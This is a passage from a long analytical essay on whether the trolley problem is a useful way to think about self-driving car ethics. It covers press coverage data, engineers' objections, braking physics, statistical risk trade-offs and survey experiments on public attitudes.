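Finding out whether the trolley problem displaced other topics requires sorting the same kind of texts in the same way every year. The French newspaper study comes closest to this. It runs from 2012, when crash dilemmas entered the press, to 2017, when the Moral Machine was already famous. The share of articles mentioning safety fell after 2014, as a critic of the trolley problem would predict.

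The number of articles mentioning safety almost certainly rose, however. The six newspapers published nearly 1,000 articles about automated vehicles in 2017, about fifty times as many as in 2012. Half of the 2017 articles, nearly 500, mentioned safety. The newspapers published only about 330 articles on automated vehicles in 2015, so even if all of those had mentioned safety, the number would have risen by roughly half in two years.

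Ethics is unlikely to have kept safety coverage from growing even faster in France, where ethics wasn't prominent enough to form a theme. The theme that visibly grew was the vehicle as a product, which was rare in 2012 but appeared in half of all articles by 2017. Lesteven and Thébert connect the increase in coverage to carmakers showing off their prototypes. Product news didn't necessarily displace safety either, since most articles covered several themes.

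In the German figures, by contrast, articles about safety and governance concerns peaked in March 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, then declined over the following years. The press had already been discussing crash dilemmas for almost six years, so their arrival can't explain the timing. The decline looks more like an ordinary news story fading. An American analysis of 1.7 million articles from 2016 to 2022, summarised by Schwarz and Faj, also found the most coverage in 2018, along with spikes in negative tone that it attributed to accidents. However, it measured sentiment, not topics, so it can't show which concerns the articles raised.

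The French researchers looked closely at how the press covered the same crash. Interest had dropped by the third day, then revived when the police released a video and again when Arizona stopped Uber's tests. Newspapers reused the same agency text, sometimes whole paragraphs. When a Tesla driver died in another crash that month, few articles connected the two. Reporters usually treated an accident as a problem for the company involved, not as evidence about automated driving in general. That habit could keep readers from learning much about reliability even if the trolley problem were unknown.

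Coverage has kept growing since. The European study found 1,251 articles in 2024 and 1,670 in 2025, an increase of a third, with peaks around robotaxi announcements. Only about nine or ten of every 100,000 articles on the sites it monitored were about self-driving cars, so editors could easily have run more on any aspect of them.

None of these studies tracks web searches or citations over time. Searches would be a weak test of displacement, because someone who looks up the trolley problem can also look up brake failures. Citations would be more useful, since researchers can write only so many papers. Researchers could check whether papers on privacy, accountability or human control became a smaller share of the literature on driverless cars as citations of the Moral Machine rose, and whether individual researchers moved from those subjects to the trolley problem.

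That last check matters because the trolley problem also brought people into the field. According to Martinho and colleagues, the ethics of transport used to get little attention and dealt with cost–benefit analysis and fair pricing. A philosopher's essay on crash dilemmas more likely took time from other essays in ethics than from engineering work such as testing lidar. Those other essays might have asked who should be held responsible for a crash, or returned to the fairness questions that the companies left out of their reports.

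## Arguments over whether driverless cars can face trolley cases

Some research papers that mention the trolley problem deny that a driverless car will ever face a trolley case. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, argue that the dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023), in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, sum up the reasons: such a choice is unlikely to come up, and the car would struggle both to recognise it and to carry out its decision. Engineers at Google were saying similar things by 2015. Their critics mostly accept that the textbook case is far-fetched but think the engineers drew the wrong conclusion from this.

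### How rare is too rare

Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's cars, said in 2016 that the cars had never had to pick between "the baby stroller or the grandmother" on any of their journeys, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asks readers how many times they, their friends or their relatives have had to decide which group of people to drive into. He argues that since this never happens to human drivers, it won't happen to self-driving cars either.

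Chatham's cars had driven only a few million miles, which is weak evidence about events this rare. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, a blog post replying to both men, cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. Brooks puts road deaths at about 1.25 million a year. Together these figures imply roughly one death for every 10 million miles, so a car no safer than average could easily have covered Chatham's distance without killing anyone, let alone facing a choice of whom to kill. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2018), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, cite an estimate that a car would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show that it fails less often than human drivers.

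The blog post then assumes one trolley case every 12 billion miles, or about 1,000 a year. The rate is invented, but the post is right that rare events add up. A thousand deaths would be less than 0.1 per cent of all road deaths, close to Templeton's guess of one in 1,000, so two people could agree on the number and still disagree about whether it matters. Even a perfect crash program wouldn't save 1,000 lives, because somebody gets hurt in a trolley case whatever the car does. The program could reduce the number of victims in some cases and only change who they are in the rest.

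A different weakness in Brooks's appeal to experience is that a driver who reacted without thinking wouldn't remember having made a choice. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, said that people in an emergency don't reason about whom to hit and that "some kind of reaction" happens instead (*Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*, Daily Herald). But Noah Goodall, a transport engineer in Virginia, points out in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that software replaces instinct in a driverless car, and that somebody may have written it years before the crash.

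The blogger also remembers an icy night when their father ran over a rabbit because braking might have sent the car into a skid. If we replace the rabbit with a pedestrian, and then with three pedestrians pushing prams, an easy decision gradually becomes a terrible one. The example shows that drivers sometimes choose between harms. But the skid was only a possibility, whereas the outcomes in a trolley case are certain.

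### What the car can know

Goodall describes a car that estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98% chance that no vehicle is in its blind spot. Taken at face value, these numbers give a 63% chance that somebody is there and will run out (0.9 × 0.7), against a 2% chance that another vehicle is alongside. To decide whether the car should change lanes, we would also need to know how bad each collision would be and whether the car could simply slow down.

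The outcomes of crashes are also uncertain. Goodall cites figures showing that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old. If the same is true of pedestrians, a car programmed only to minimise expected deaths should hit the 20-year-old if it had to hit one of the two. Most Moral Machine users preferred to hit the older person, but they had been told that whoever the car hit would die.

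In a 2016 paper, Nyholm and Jilles Smids based their two main objections on uncertainty and responsibility. Nyholm recalls that when teachers present the footbridge case, a student often asks whether you would go to jail for pushing the man, and the teacher says to ignore that. After a real crash, people immediately ask who was responsible.

Basl and Behrends think that these objections are easy to answer. A philosopher can imagine a switch with only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, or specify who would be legally liable. They are right that thought experiments can include probabilities. But someone who says we should kill one person to save five hasn't said what to do if the switch might fail, or if the five might jump clear. We would have to ask again for each new set of probabilities. The revised example is also no longer a trolley case, because the harm is no longer certain.

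The engineers object more specifically that cars cannot tell what kind of people they might hit. Urmson said that Google's cars could not judge the worth of one person against another, such as a "convict versus nun". Brooks discusses a half-serious proposal in Newsweek that people could carry phones telling nearby cars what type of person they are, but he doubts that a robber would choose the honest setting. Cars have trouble even with much simpler questions, such as whether the street is clear. Holstein and colleagues imagine heavy weather in which the radar shows a clear street and the camera shows an obstacle straight ahead, so the software has to choose which reading to use.

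This is a good objection to the Moral Machine, whose scenarios include executives and criminals, but a weaker one to the general idea that driverless cars can face trolley cases. A car can tell one person from five, or a cyclist from a parked car, without knowing anyone's occupation. Urmson himself said that the system worked hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and lastly things that don't move. That is a ranking of what to hit, and the car could follow it using the categories it already had. The technical limits may also be temporary, since software can already estimate a stranger's age from a photograph. If it could one day do so reliably on a wet night, a company that wanted its cars to ignore age would need a moral reason.

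### Braking, swerving and slowing down earlier

Chatham thought the right answer to these dilemmas was almost always "slam on the brakes". He explained that a car has better information about what is directly in front of it than about what is to the side, and can control a hard stop more precisely than a swerve. According to Nyholm, the philosopher Rebecca Davnall goes further, arguing that if the car is working normally and somebody is too close for it to stop, braking hard will always be safer than swerving.

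Some arithmetic helps here. Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, on a dry road where the friction between tyres and road is 0.8. This means that the tyres can slow the car by at most 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, about 7.8 m/s². The stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 7.8) ≈ 12 m

If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead and the car brakes as hard as it can, it hits her at about 22 km/h.

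If it swerves, it has to share the tyres' grip between steering and braking. The two forces act at right angles, so they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. A car that accelerates sideways at 5 m/s² has

√(7.8² − 5²) ≈ 6 m/s²

left for braking. After 10 m, it has moved about 2 m to the side, but its forward speed is still about 31 km/h. Including the sideways motion, it is travelling at nearly 35 km/h, so it would hit anyone standing there with about two and a half times the energy of the straight-line collision.

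If there is a person in each place, the car should normally brake and stay straight, which doesn't require comparing the two people. The example also shows that a realistic trolley case is hard to build at city speeds, because an adult would usually survive being hit at 22 km/h. According to Nyholm, Johannes Himmelreich sees the opposite problem at high speed, where a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast for any meaningful choice about it.

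But the example doesn't prove that braking is always best. If the next lane is empty, moving 2 m sideways is enough to miss the pedestrian completely. The advantage of swerving also grows with speed, because the distance a car needs to stop increases with the square of its speed, while the distance it needs to move aside increases only in proportion. At 100 km/h the same car needs about 49 m to stop. If it used all its grip for steering, it could in theory move 2 m sideways in about 20 m. That leaves a stretch of nearly 30 m in which it can dodge but can't stop, and if the only space to dodge into has someone in it, the car does have a choice. (These figures ignore the moment before the brakes or steering take effect. They also assume working brakes, which the Moral Machine took away.)

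Chatham's better point was that a car in this position had usually made a mistake "a couple of seconds earlier". The example supports him. At 45 km/h, 5 km/h slower than it was driving, the car would have stopped in just under 10 m and avoided both the collision and the dilemma.

The novelist Dorothy Allison reacted similarly to a puzzle about whether to use the only lifeboat to save five people or one. According to Nyholm, she refused to choose and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks this is the sensible response to most trolley cases too.

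Driving slowly enough to stop in time is the right response for anyone designing a car, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. A pedestrian could step out 5 m ahead instead of 10 m, and a car that could always stop in time would have to drive very slowly past every parked van. Driving more slowly saves some people but delays everyone else, so somebody still has to decide how slowly the car should go. That is a serious ethical decision, but it doesn't require choosing a victim.

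### No single moment of choice

Roff objects that a driverless car doesn't make one big decision. It has to keep acting on uncertain beliefs while it revises them, whereas a chess program can see the whole board and wait for its opponent to move.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car estimates a 10% chance that a shape beside a parked van is a child about to step out. The next sensor reading is four times as likely if there is a child as if there isn't, so the estimate rises to about 31%, and another reading like that raises it to 64%. These readings arrive within a fraction of a second. A sensible planner would ease off the accelerator at 10%, brake gently at 31% and brake hard at 64%. In a trolley case, the car would wait until it was certain that the child was there before deciding what to do.

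Roff adds that engineers couldn't simply program in the correct answer to a dilemma. A system that learns from rewards would need to practise the situation hundreds or thousands of times, and somebody would have to tell it each time whether it had chosen well. She mentions a team at Carnegie Mellon University that let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to fly. Philosophers don't agree on what the correct answer is, and the mathematics can't supply it.

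Roff's account of how the car works is convincing, but it doesn't show that the car never chooses. There may still be moments when every available path probably ends in a collision. The planner will then take the path with the highest expected reward, so its choice depends on how heavily the engineers penalised each kind of collision. Roff would probably agree, since she thinks it absurd to give a car a moral duty not to kill but reasonable to question the engineers who set its objectives.

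Basl and Behrends argue that the trolley problem arises in choosing a car's training data. They imagine two programmers arguing about how many unavoidable crashes to include. One wants the car to do the right thing in a crash, even if crashes are rare. The other worries that training time spent on crashes will make the car worse at ordinary driving, so that it crashes more often.

Suppose that training for dilemmas would save five lives a year in dilemmas but lead to 20 more deaths in ordinary driving (these numbers are invented too). A programmer who wants to save as many lives as possible should then leave the dilemmas out, even though the car may sometimes steer into five people when it could have hit one. The programmer would have counted everyone, but someone watching a video of that crash would conclude that the programmer didn't care about numbers. Basl and Behrends claim only that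 such a trade-off is possible. That is enough for their argument, because engineers then can't work out how to train the car from a verdict on a single crash.

In some newer cars, one neural network does the driving from start to finish and learns largely by copying human drivers, so nobody writes a penalty for each kind of collision. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that such cars need something like practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis, and that dilemmas about whom to sacrifice fail to capture the ordinary complexity of driving. In these cars it is even harder to find a line of code that determined who was hit. But a company still decides which drivers the car copies, and if those drivers pass too close to cyclists, the car presumably will too.

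### Dilemmas as tests of principles

The philosopher Geoff Keeling has defended the comparison at length, and his defense doesn't depend on trolley cases ever happening. As Nyholm explains, Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which doesn't exactly describe any real gas but is still useful in theory. Thinking about a simplified crash could help us work out our priorities in the same way.

Goodall gives an example of this that resembles the seatbelt case at Lowell. If a company tells its cars to maximise safety at all times, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists will hit the one wearing a helmet. The case is quick to describe and reveals a problem the company might otherwise have missed. Perhaps the car should ignore helmets, or perhaps maximising safety isn't the only thing that matters.

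According to Nyholm, Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White also find Foot's and Thomson's early trolley papers useful, because they help to distinguish people already involved in a dangerous situation from people who are not. A car that mounts the pavement to avoid a pedestrian in the road endangers someone who was not involved. That is a reason not to swerve, even if swerving would reduce the number of people hit, and it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's age or job.

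*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) accepts that dilemmas have proper uses in machine ethics but objects to using them to validate an algorithm. This seems right. The helmet case can show that a rule is bad, but acceptable answers to a hundred dilemmas would not show that a car is safe. Many of the dilemmas have no agreed answer, and none of them tests whether the car can detect a cyclist in the dark.

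Keeling's analogy is also limited because physicists know roughly when real gases stop behaving like ideal ones and can correct for it, while nobody has a similar correction for moving from certain death to a one-in-a-million chance of death. Trolley cases can therefore help decide whether a factor such as age or wearing a helmet should count at all, but they are much less help in deciding how much risk it is acceptable to impose on somebody, which is what a car's designers have to decide most often.

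### The statistical trolley problem

Azim Shariff, who helped to create the Moral Machine, gave a strong reply to the charge that these choices hardly ever come up. He and his colleagues agreed that life-or-death dilemmas would be rare, as Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) reports, but he said that the cars would constantly be shifting risk from some people to others. For example, a car with a truck on its right and a bicycle lane on its left might always drive slightly closer to the bicycle lane, which would make it slightly less likely to hit other vehicles and slightly more likely to hit cyclists. Nobody would notice the difference on a single trip, but over billions of trips either more cyclists or more passengers will die. Shariff called this the "statistical trolley problem".

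Suppose that each time a car passes a cyclist, moving 20 cm away from the bicycle lane lowers the chance of hitting the cyclist by 1 in 10 million but raises the chance of a collision that endangers the car's occupants by 1 in 20 million. These figures are invented, and no passenger could feel the difference. Over a billion passes, however, the move would lead to an average of 100 fewer collisions with cyclists and 50 more that endanger occupants.

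On these numbers, the car should obviously move over. The choice is harder if the car can move over twice as far. The table adds more invented figures, all for a billion passes.

| Position in the lane | Collisions for cyclists | Collisions for occupants | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual position | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| 20 cm away from the cyclists | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 40 cm away from the cyclists | 160 | 160 | 320 |

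A company that wanted as few collisions as possible would choose 20 cm. One that wanted to protect whichever group was worse off would choose 40 cm, since no group then has more than 160 collisions. One that refused to add any risk for its own customers would stay at the current position. If 1 in 20 of the cyclists' collisions is fatal but only 1 in 200 of the occupants', there would be about 15 deaths at the current position, 10.5 at 20 cm and 9 at 40 cm, so a company that only wanted to save lives would choose 40 cm.

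Google had already patented something close to this. Goodall describes a 2014 patent in which a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would be less serious. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than the drivers of small cars. Goodall thinks this may be legal but seems unfair, because it "transfers risk from one party to another, without anyone's consent". Urmson, one of the patent's two inventors, said the following year that his cars couldn't decide which pedestrian to hit. His statement is compatible with the patent, because a car can make a small-car driver's journey slightly more dangerous without identifying that driver.

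This reply refutes the claim that driverless cars will almost never have to distribute harm, but it is a weaker defense of trolley cases. Harm isn't certain on any particular pass, the company doesn't know who will eventually be hit, and it can change the program after reviewing collision records. The car also usually has more than two options. It could slow down, which would make both groups safer but lengthen the trip.

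We can estimate whether slowing down would be worthwhile. Goodall quotes US government guidance that valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. If slowing down delays one person by one second per pass, the delays over a billion passes add up to about 278,000 hours, worth about $3.7 million. Slowing down is therefore worth it if it prevents even one death in a billion passes. Someone who thinks of the problem only as cyclists against passengers might never do this calculation.

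### Planning by risk

Goodall wants engineers to treat the ethics of driving as a branch of risk management. For each available action, the car would multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability, then add up the results. A nuclear plant with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected loss of one life, and a lane change also carries some expected harm, though much less.

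Another Google patent shows how this might work in a car. A car has stopped at a junction behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. It could move left to see the light, but moving has risks. Goodall reproduces the patent's example figures.

| What could go wrong | How bad | Probability | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
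| An oncoming vehicle hits it | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits it from behind in the left lane | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| It hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| It loses useful information from its camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| It loses useful information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if it plans to turn, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

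If the car isn't planning to turn right, the penalties add up to 8, so it should move only if seeing the light is worth more than that. This is a practical example of Roff's planning with incomplete information, in which the car acts partly to find out more.

The table contains many moral judgements. In it, hitting a pedestrian counts as 20 times as bad as being hit by a large truck. Spoiling a planned turn has a penalty of 50, the same as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian, and hardly anyone would accept that trade if they saw it written down. Goodall notes that the figures are only examples and may never have been used, but a company that plans this way has to put some number in every row. He sees this as an advantage, because investigators could look up the numbers after a crash and the public could argue about them. That wouldn't be possible with a network that had learned to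 drive by copying people.

One problem Goodall acknowledges is that adding up expected deaths treats all ways of spreading a risk as equal. Ten people who each have a 1% chance of dying count the same as one person with a 10% chance. He suggests giving a life more weight as death becomes more likely, so that the car tends to spread the danger across more people. He observes that people don't consult the value of a statistical life when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. Another problem is accidental discrimination. A car might leave a bigger gap behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in a collision, which tend to be heavy. It would then follow small, cheap cars more closely and hit them more often, and their owners may be poorer.

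The main alternative is to give the car rules in order of priority. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and his colleague Sarah Thornton proposed in 2015 that a car should avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third, the same order Urmson described. Goodall objects that strict priorities ignore probability. A car that must avoid hitting another vehicle whenever possible might speed up for a 1% chance of escaping, instead of braking and having a minor bump. A designer could avoid this by using the order to set penalties, as the patent does, instead of making each rule absolute.

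More recently, Gerdes has looked to traffic law. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes his work with engineers at Ford on cases such as a bicycle suddenly entering the car's lane, where the car could either hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. Gerdes thinks the answer is already in the social contract between road users, which is set out in traffic laws and the courts' interpretations of them. This approach is attractive because a company would not have to invent its own morality, and drivers in the oncoming lane could rely on rules they already know.

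The approach also takes into account who caused the danger, which trolley cases usually leave out. Nyholm cites the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, who think this matters in real traffic. If one person's recklessness creates the emergency, it may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

But a car has to judge correctly who was being reckless. In a 2023 interview, Gerdes discussed a cyclist "blowing through a red light". Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) replies that cyclists in nearly a dozen American states may legally ride through a red light after slowing down and checking that it is safe, and that studies have found this reduces crashes. A car that assumed every such cyclist was breaking the law would put extra risk on people who were riding legally and, if the studies are right, more safely than if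 they had waited.

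## Survey experiments on what the framing does to people's answers and fears

Users of the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups a car should kill, so those who thought the car should ignore age or gender could not say so. Several researchers have since changed the format to see whether the answers change. Fewer have tested whether the dilemmas make people more afraid of the cars, as critics claim. The two questions require different evidence, because someone can give a firm answer about whom a car should hit without ever having worried about it, and someone who does worry may not have got that worry from a newspaper.

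### Letting people choose equal treatment

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain what self-driving cars should do in crashes. The samples roughly matched each country's mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 1,129 participants to a group that had to pick a side, for example by saying whether the car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

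When there were only two options, 87.7% of respondents chose to save women, but when equal treatment was a third option, 97.9% chose that. These results are compatible, because people who think gender is irrelevant must still pick someone when there are only two options, and a dim memory of "women and children first" would be enough to tip most of them toward women. The two-option question measures which way people lean when forced to choose, so the three-option question would be more useful to a government deciding whether a car may consider gender at all.

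The third option had an unfair advantage, since it was the only one that didn't mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered features such as age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car.

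In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers agreed that the method affects the result, but they thought the wording was partly responsible, since the third option could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that the second study's milder rewording had already cut support for equal treatment by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but a preference that still gets 85% or more after the rewording is not fragile.

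The team also had unpublished data. After the 13 crashes, users could visit a page with nine sliders, one of which had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. Putting the slider in the middle meant valuing both equally. In all, 585,531 users moved at least one slider. Each slider started at a position the software predicted from the user's answers to the crashes, so a user who only nudged it would have stayed close to those answers. The researchers therefore looked separately at the people who had moved each slider, and found much the same pattern.

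| What the car might consider | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option | Most common tendency on the sliders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | Equal treatment was not the most common answer | Save more people |
| Age | About 80% equal | Save the young |
| Obeying the law | 53.1% spare the law-abiding (reworded) | Spare the law-abiding |
| Gender | 97.9% equal, or 92.6% reworded | Equal |
| Fitness | 88.8% equal (reworded) | Equal |
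| Social status | 84.7% equal (reworded) | Equal |

The two methods clearly disagree only about age. That difference could come from the samples, the wording or the sliders' starting positions, and nobody has separated their effects. Their other results are fairly consistent. In both, people care about the number of lives at stake, care somewhat about the law and don't want a car to take gender, fitness or status into account.

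The result for status is the most awkward for the original experiment. Users had favoured executives over homeless people in their clicks, but they favoured equality when they set the sliders. The researchers suggest that the clicks revealed a bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on. Some of these researchers had helped to build a voting program from the clicks, and it would have acted on that bias.

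### Fifteen seconds to answer

Another experiment, with 406 people in November 2021, changed several features of the format at once. Each participant judged eight crashes in fairly realistic drawings, seen from the position of a passenger, a pedestrian or an onlooker. Some had 15 seconds to answer, while others had unlimited time. All could answer "no preference".

They chose that answer 18.9% of the time. In 62.5% of cases they wanted the car to swerve, sparing the pedestrians and endangering the passengers, and in 18.6% they wanted it to carry on. Time pressure made people more likely to choose swerving. The viewpoint made no detectable difference.

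The 18.9% share is far below Bigman and Gray's 97.9%, but people had much better reasons to choose in these crashes. The drawings varied only how many people were on the road and in the car, and whether the car had a red or green light, and most people think numbers and the law matter. "No preference" was most common when there were as many pedestrians as passengers. A third option seems to make a very large difference mainly when people must otherwise choose on grounds they reject.

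Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, complain that experiments of this sort often have little real-world validity, and recommend virtual reality or simulators so that participants feel more involved in the choice. That would better show how people react in an emergency, but it is less clear that it would give a carmaker better advice. The company writes its software months before any emergency, and could reasonably prefer the answers people give when they have had time to think.

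### Dividing a small risk

In all of these surveys somebody was certain to be hit. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) asked Germans about ordinary traffic instead. Participants saw a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and could slide it left or right in 99 steps. The chance of any collision was very small, but it grew as the car got closer to either road user and was lowest in the middle. A collision would kill everybody in both vehicles.

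When one neighbouring car had more people in it than the other, participants moved the yellow car from the middle towards the emptier one. An invented example shows why this can make sense. Suppose the left-hand car holds five people, the right-hand car holds one, and any collision kills everyone in both cars involved. In the middle position, the yellow car has a 1 in a million chance of hitting each neighbour. Moving right might reduce the chance of hitting the left-hand car to 0.6 in a million and raise the chance of hitting the right-hand car to 1.6 in a million. Over a million trips, expected collisions rise from 2 to 2.2, but expected deaths in the neighbouring cars fall from 6 to 4.6. The risk to anyone in the yellow car rises by a tenth.

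Surprisingly, people accepted this extra risk for themselves. When the yellow car was empty, participants moved it about 2.3 steps for each extra person in the fuller car. When they imagined sitting in the yellow car, they moved it about 2.0 steps, a difference well within the margin of error. Participants moved the yellow car only eight or nine steps when the number of people rose from one to five, less than a fifth of the way from the middle to the edge.

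The participants seemed to know what they were giving up. Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back and asked 51 to find the safest position for the yellow car's passenger, and their average answer was exactly the middle.

Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma, in which people want other buyers to have self-sacrificing cars but don't want one themselves, may be milder for everyday risks than for certain death. This is plausible, but the surveys differed. Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether people would buy a car that might sacrifice them, whereas the German survey didn't involve buying a car. Accepting a slightly larger share of a tiny risk is also a much smaller sacrifice than agreeing to die. The sample was less representative than it sounds, because only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both comprehension questions correctly and stayed in the study.

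The survey is still an improvement for anyone who wants advice on programming a car, since the software has to set the car's position in the lane all the time. However, it kept a restriction from the trolley problem: participants could steer but not slow down.

### Do dilemmas make people distrust the cars?

These findings concern how people answer when a researcher asks. Sam Anthony, a co-founder of the company Perceptive Automata, and the psychologist Julian De Freitas make a broader charge against the trolley framing in a short Axios piece, *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*. They write that media coverage of the experiments "may be contributing to public distrust". They reason, without offering measurements, that the coverage tells readers that the cars will really face such choices and that the developers' own ethics will settle who dies.

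An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) suggests that people overestimate vivid, easily imagined dangers and pay too little attention to common ones such as ordinary road accidents. If they associate driverless cars with deadly trolley collisions, they may reject cars that drive more safely than they do.

Furey and Hill (2020) state their claim without hedging in their title, *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self‑driving cars*. Furey, who had taught the week of trolley cases at Lowell, and Hill argue that the Moral Machine shows people only the kind of case in which saving the most lives looks right. But most people think you may refuse to turn a trolley onto your own four children, even to save five strangers. So a car that protects the family inside it needn't be immoral, and buyers don't have to choose between a moral car and one they would want.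 (A parent's special duty may not pass to the company that programs the car, though.) Furey and Hill say that by leaving out such cases, the project has created "unnecessary public resistance" that will lead to deaths.

Their evidence for the last step is weak. They report that the Moral Machine was the top Google result on the ethics of self-driving cars, and that attention soared around the time it began. This suggests that many people saw it, but doesn't show how it affected them. The dates are also a problem for their claim that the project is largely responsible for the conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues found that conflict in surveys they finished before the website opened, so the website could not have produced it, though the survey questions might have helped to.

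The Moral Machine's creators were also worried about trust, but they thought leaving the dilemmas unsettled could put people off self-driving cars, whereas their critics thought talking about the dilemmas could. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) lists three obstacles to adoption: ethical dilemmas, overreactions to accidents, and the difficulty of understanding how the cars decide.

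Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns people to read about either a crash dilemma or something else and then measures their trust in self-driving cars.

The closest study is a small German one, *Let the Driver off the Hook?* (2024), in which Kuhn, Reit and colleagues gave 33 people from a university an eight-minute ride in a simulated driverless car. They then asked the participants to imagine that a child had run into the road after a ball, and showed them several endings in random order. In one the car hit a truck and killed the participant, in another it killed an elderly person on the pavement, and in a third it killed the child. Participants also saw a neutral scene for comparison.

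After each ending, participants filled in a questionnaire about their emotions, their well-being and whether they intended to use such a car. Their answers differed between endings. The researchers also recorded brain activity in 21 participants and facial expressions in the other 12. They found no statistically significant differences in either, which they attributed to the small number of participants in each group.

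So a description of a crash can affect what people say about using a car, at least for the next few minutes. But the study compared one outcome with another, and everyone in it had already encountered the dilemma, so it can't show whether people would have trusted the cars more if nobody had brought the subject up.

The 2021 experiment with the 15-second limit has the same weakness. After the eight crashes, its 406 participants read six descriptions of self-driving cars and rated how likely they were to use each one. Crash statistics lowered the ratings, and comparing those statistics with human drivers' crashes raised them. Everyone read the descriptions in the same order, which may explain some of the change. Still, the results suggest that people's willingness to use these cars shifts easily. This makes the critics' claim more believable, but it also suggests that the harm done by one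 article about a dilemma could disappear with the next article about something else.

### What potential buyers put first

*Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* (Gill, 2021) has the best evidence against dismissing the dilemmas as a distraction. In the main study, 1,006 Americans divided 100 points among ten challenges according to how important it was to overcome each one before they would adopt a driverless car.

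| Challenge | Average points |
| --- | --- |
| Whether to harm the passenger or the pedestrian | 13.8 |
| Bad weather | 12.1 |
| Recognising objects | 11.4 |
| Driving in the inner city | 10.0 |
| Whether to protect the young or the old | 9.8 |
| Who is liable for harm | 9.6 |
| Recognising gestures | 9.6 |
| Who pays the fines | 8.5 |
| Data privacy | 8.2 |
| What to do at a yellow light | 7.0 |

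The dilemma between passenger and pedestrian came first, with a statistically significant lead over each of the others. It led bad weather by only 0.135 standard deviations and yellow lights by 0.7. In a second study, 672 Canadian business students divided the points by risk, and the same dilemma came first.

These results don't show that buyers care more about dilemmas than about reliability. The four technical challenges got 43 points in total and the two dilemmas got 24, although the dilemmas averaged slightly more per item (11.8 against 10.8). The comparison depends partly on how finely a researcher divides each subject.

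The wording matters more, because the dilemma is the only one of the top four challenges that mentions harming someone. A car that can't cope with snow may also kill a pedestrian, but "susceptibility to weather" sounds like an inconvenience. Gill expected the result for this reason. People judge a risk by how much dread it produces and tend to neglect how likely it is, and most don't picture a death when they think about technical faults. If Gill had asked about "failing to see a child in heavy rain", the order might well have been different.

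This is close to the mechanism described in the World Economic Forum article. Gill concludes that companies and regulators should address the dilemmas, because customers will judge the cars by them whether or not this is rational. A critic could accept every number in the study and conclude instead that people should stop presenting driverless cars through these dilemmas.

One null result in the study counts weakly against the critics. About one participant in seven had previously taken part in research on driverless car dilemmas, and these people ranked the challenges no differently from the others. If exposure to dilemmas created the concern, they should have ranked the dilemma higher. But everybody had just read a briefing that explained the dilemma and had to answer comprehension questions about it, which may have removed any earlier difference. Taking part in a study is also different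 from reading the news.

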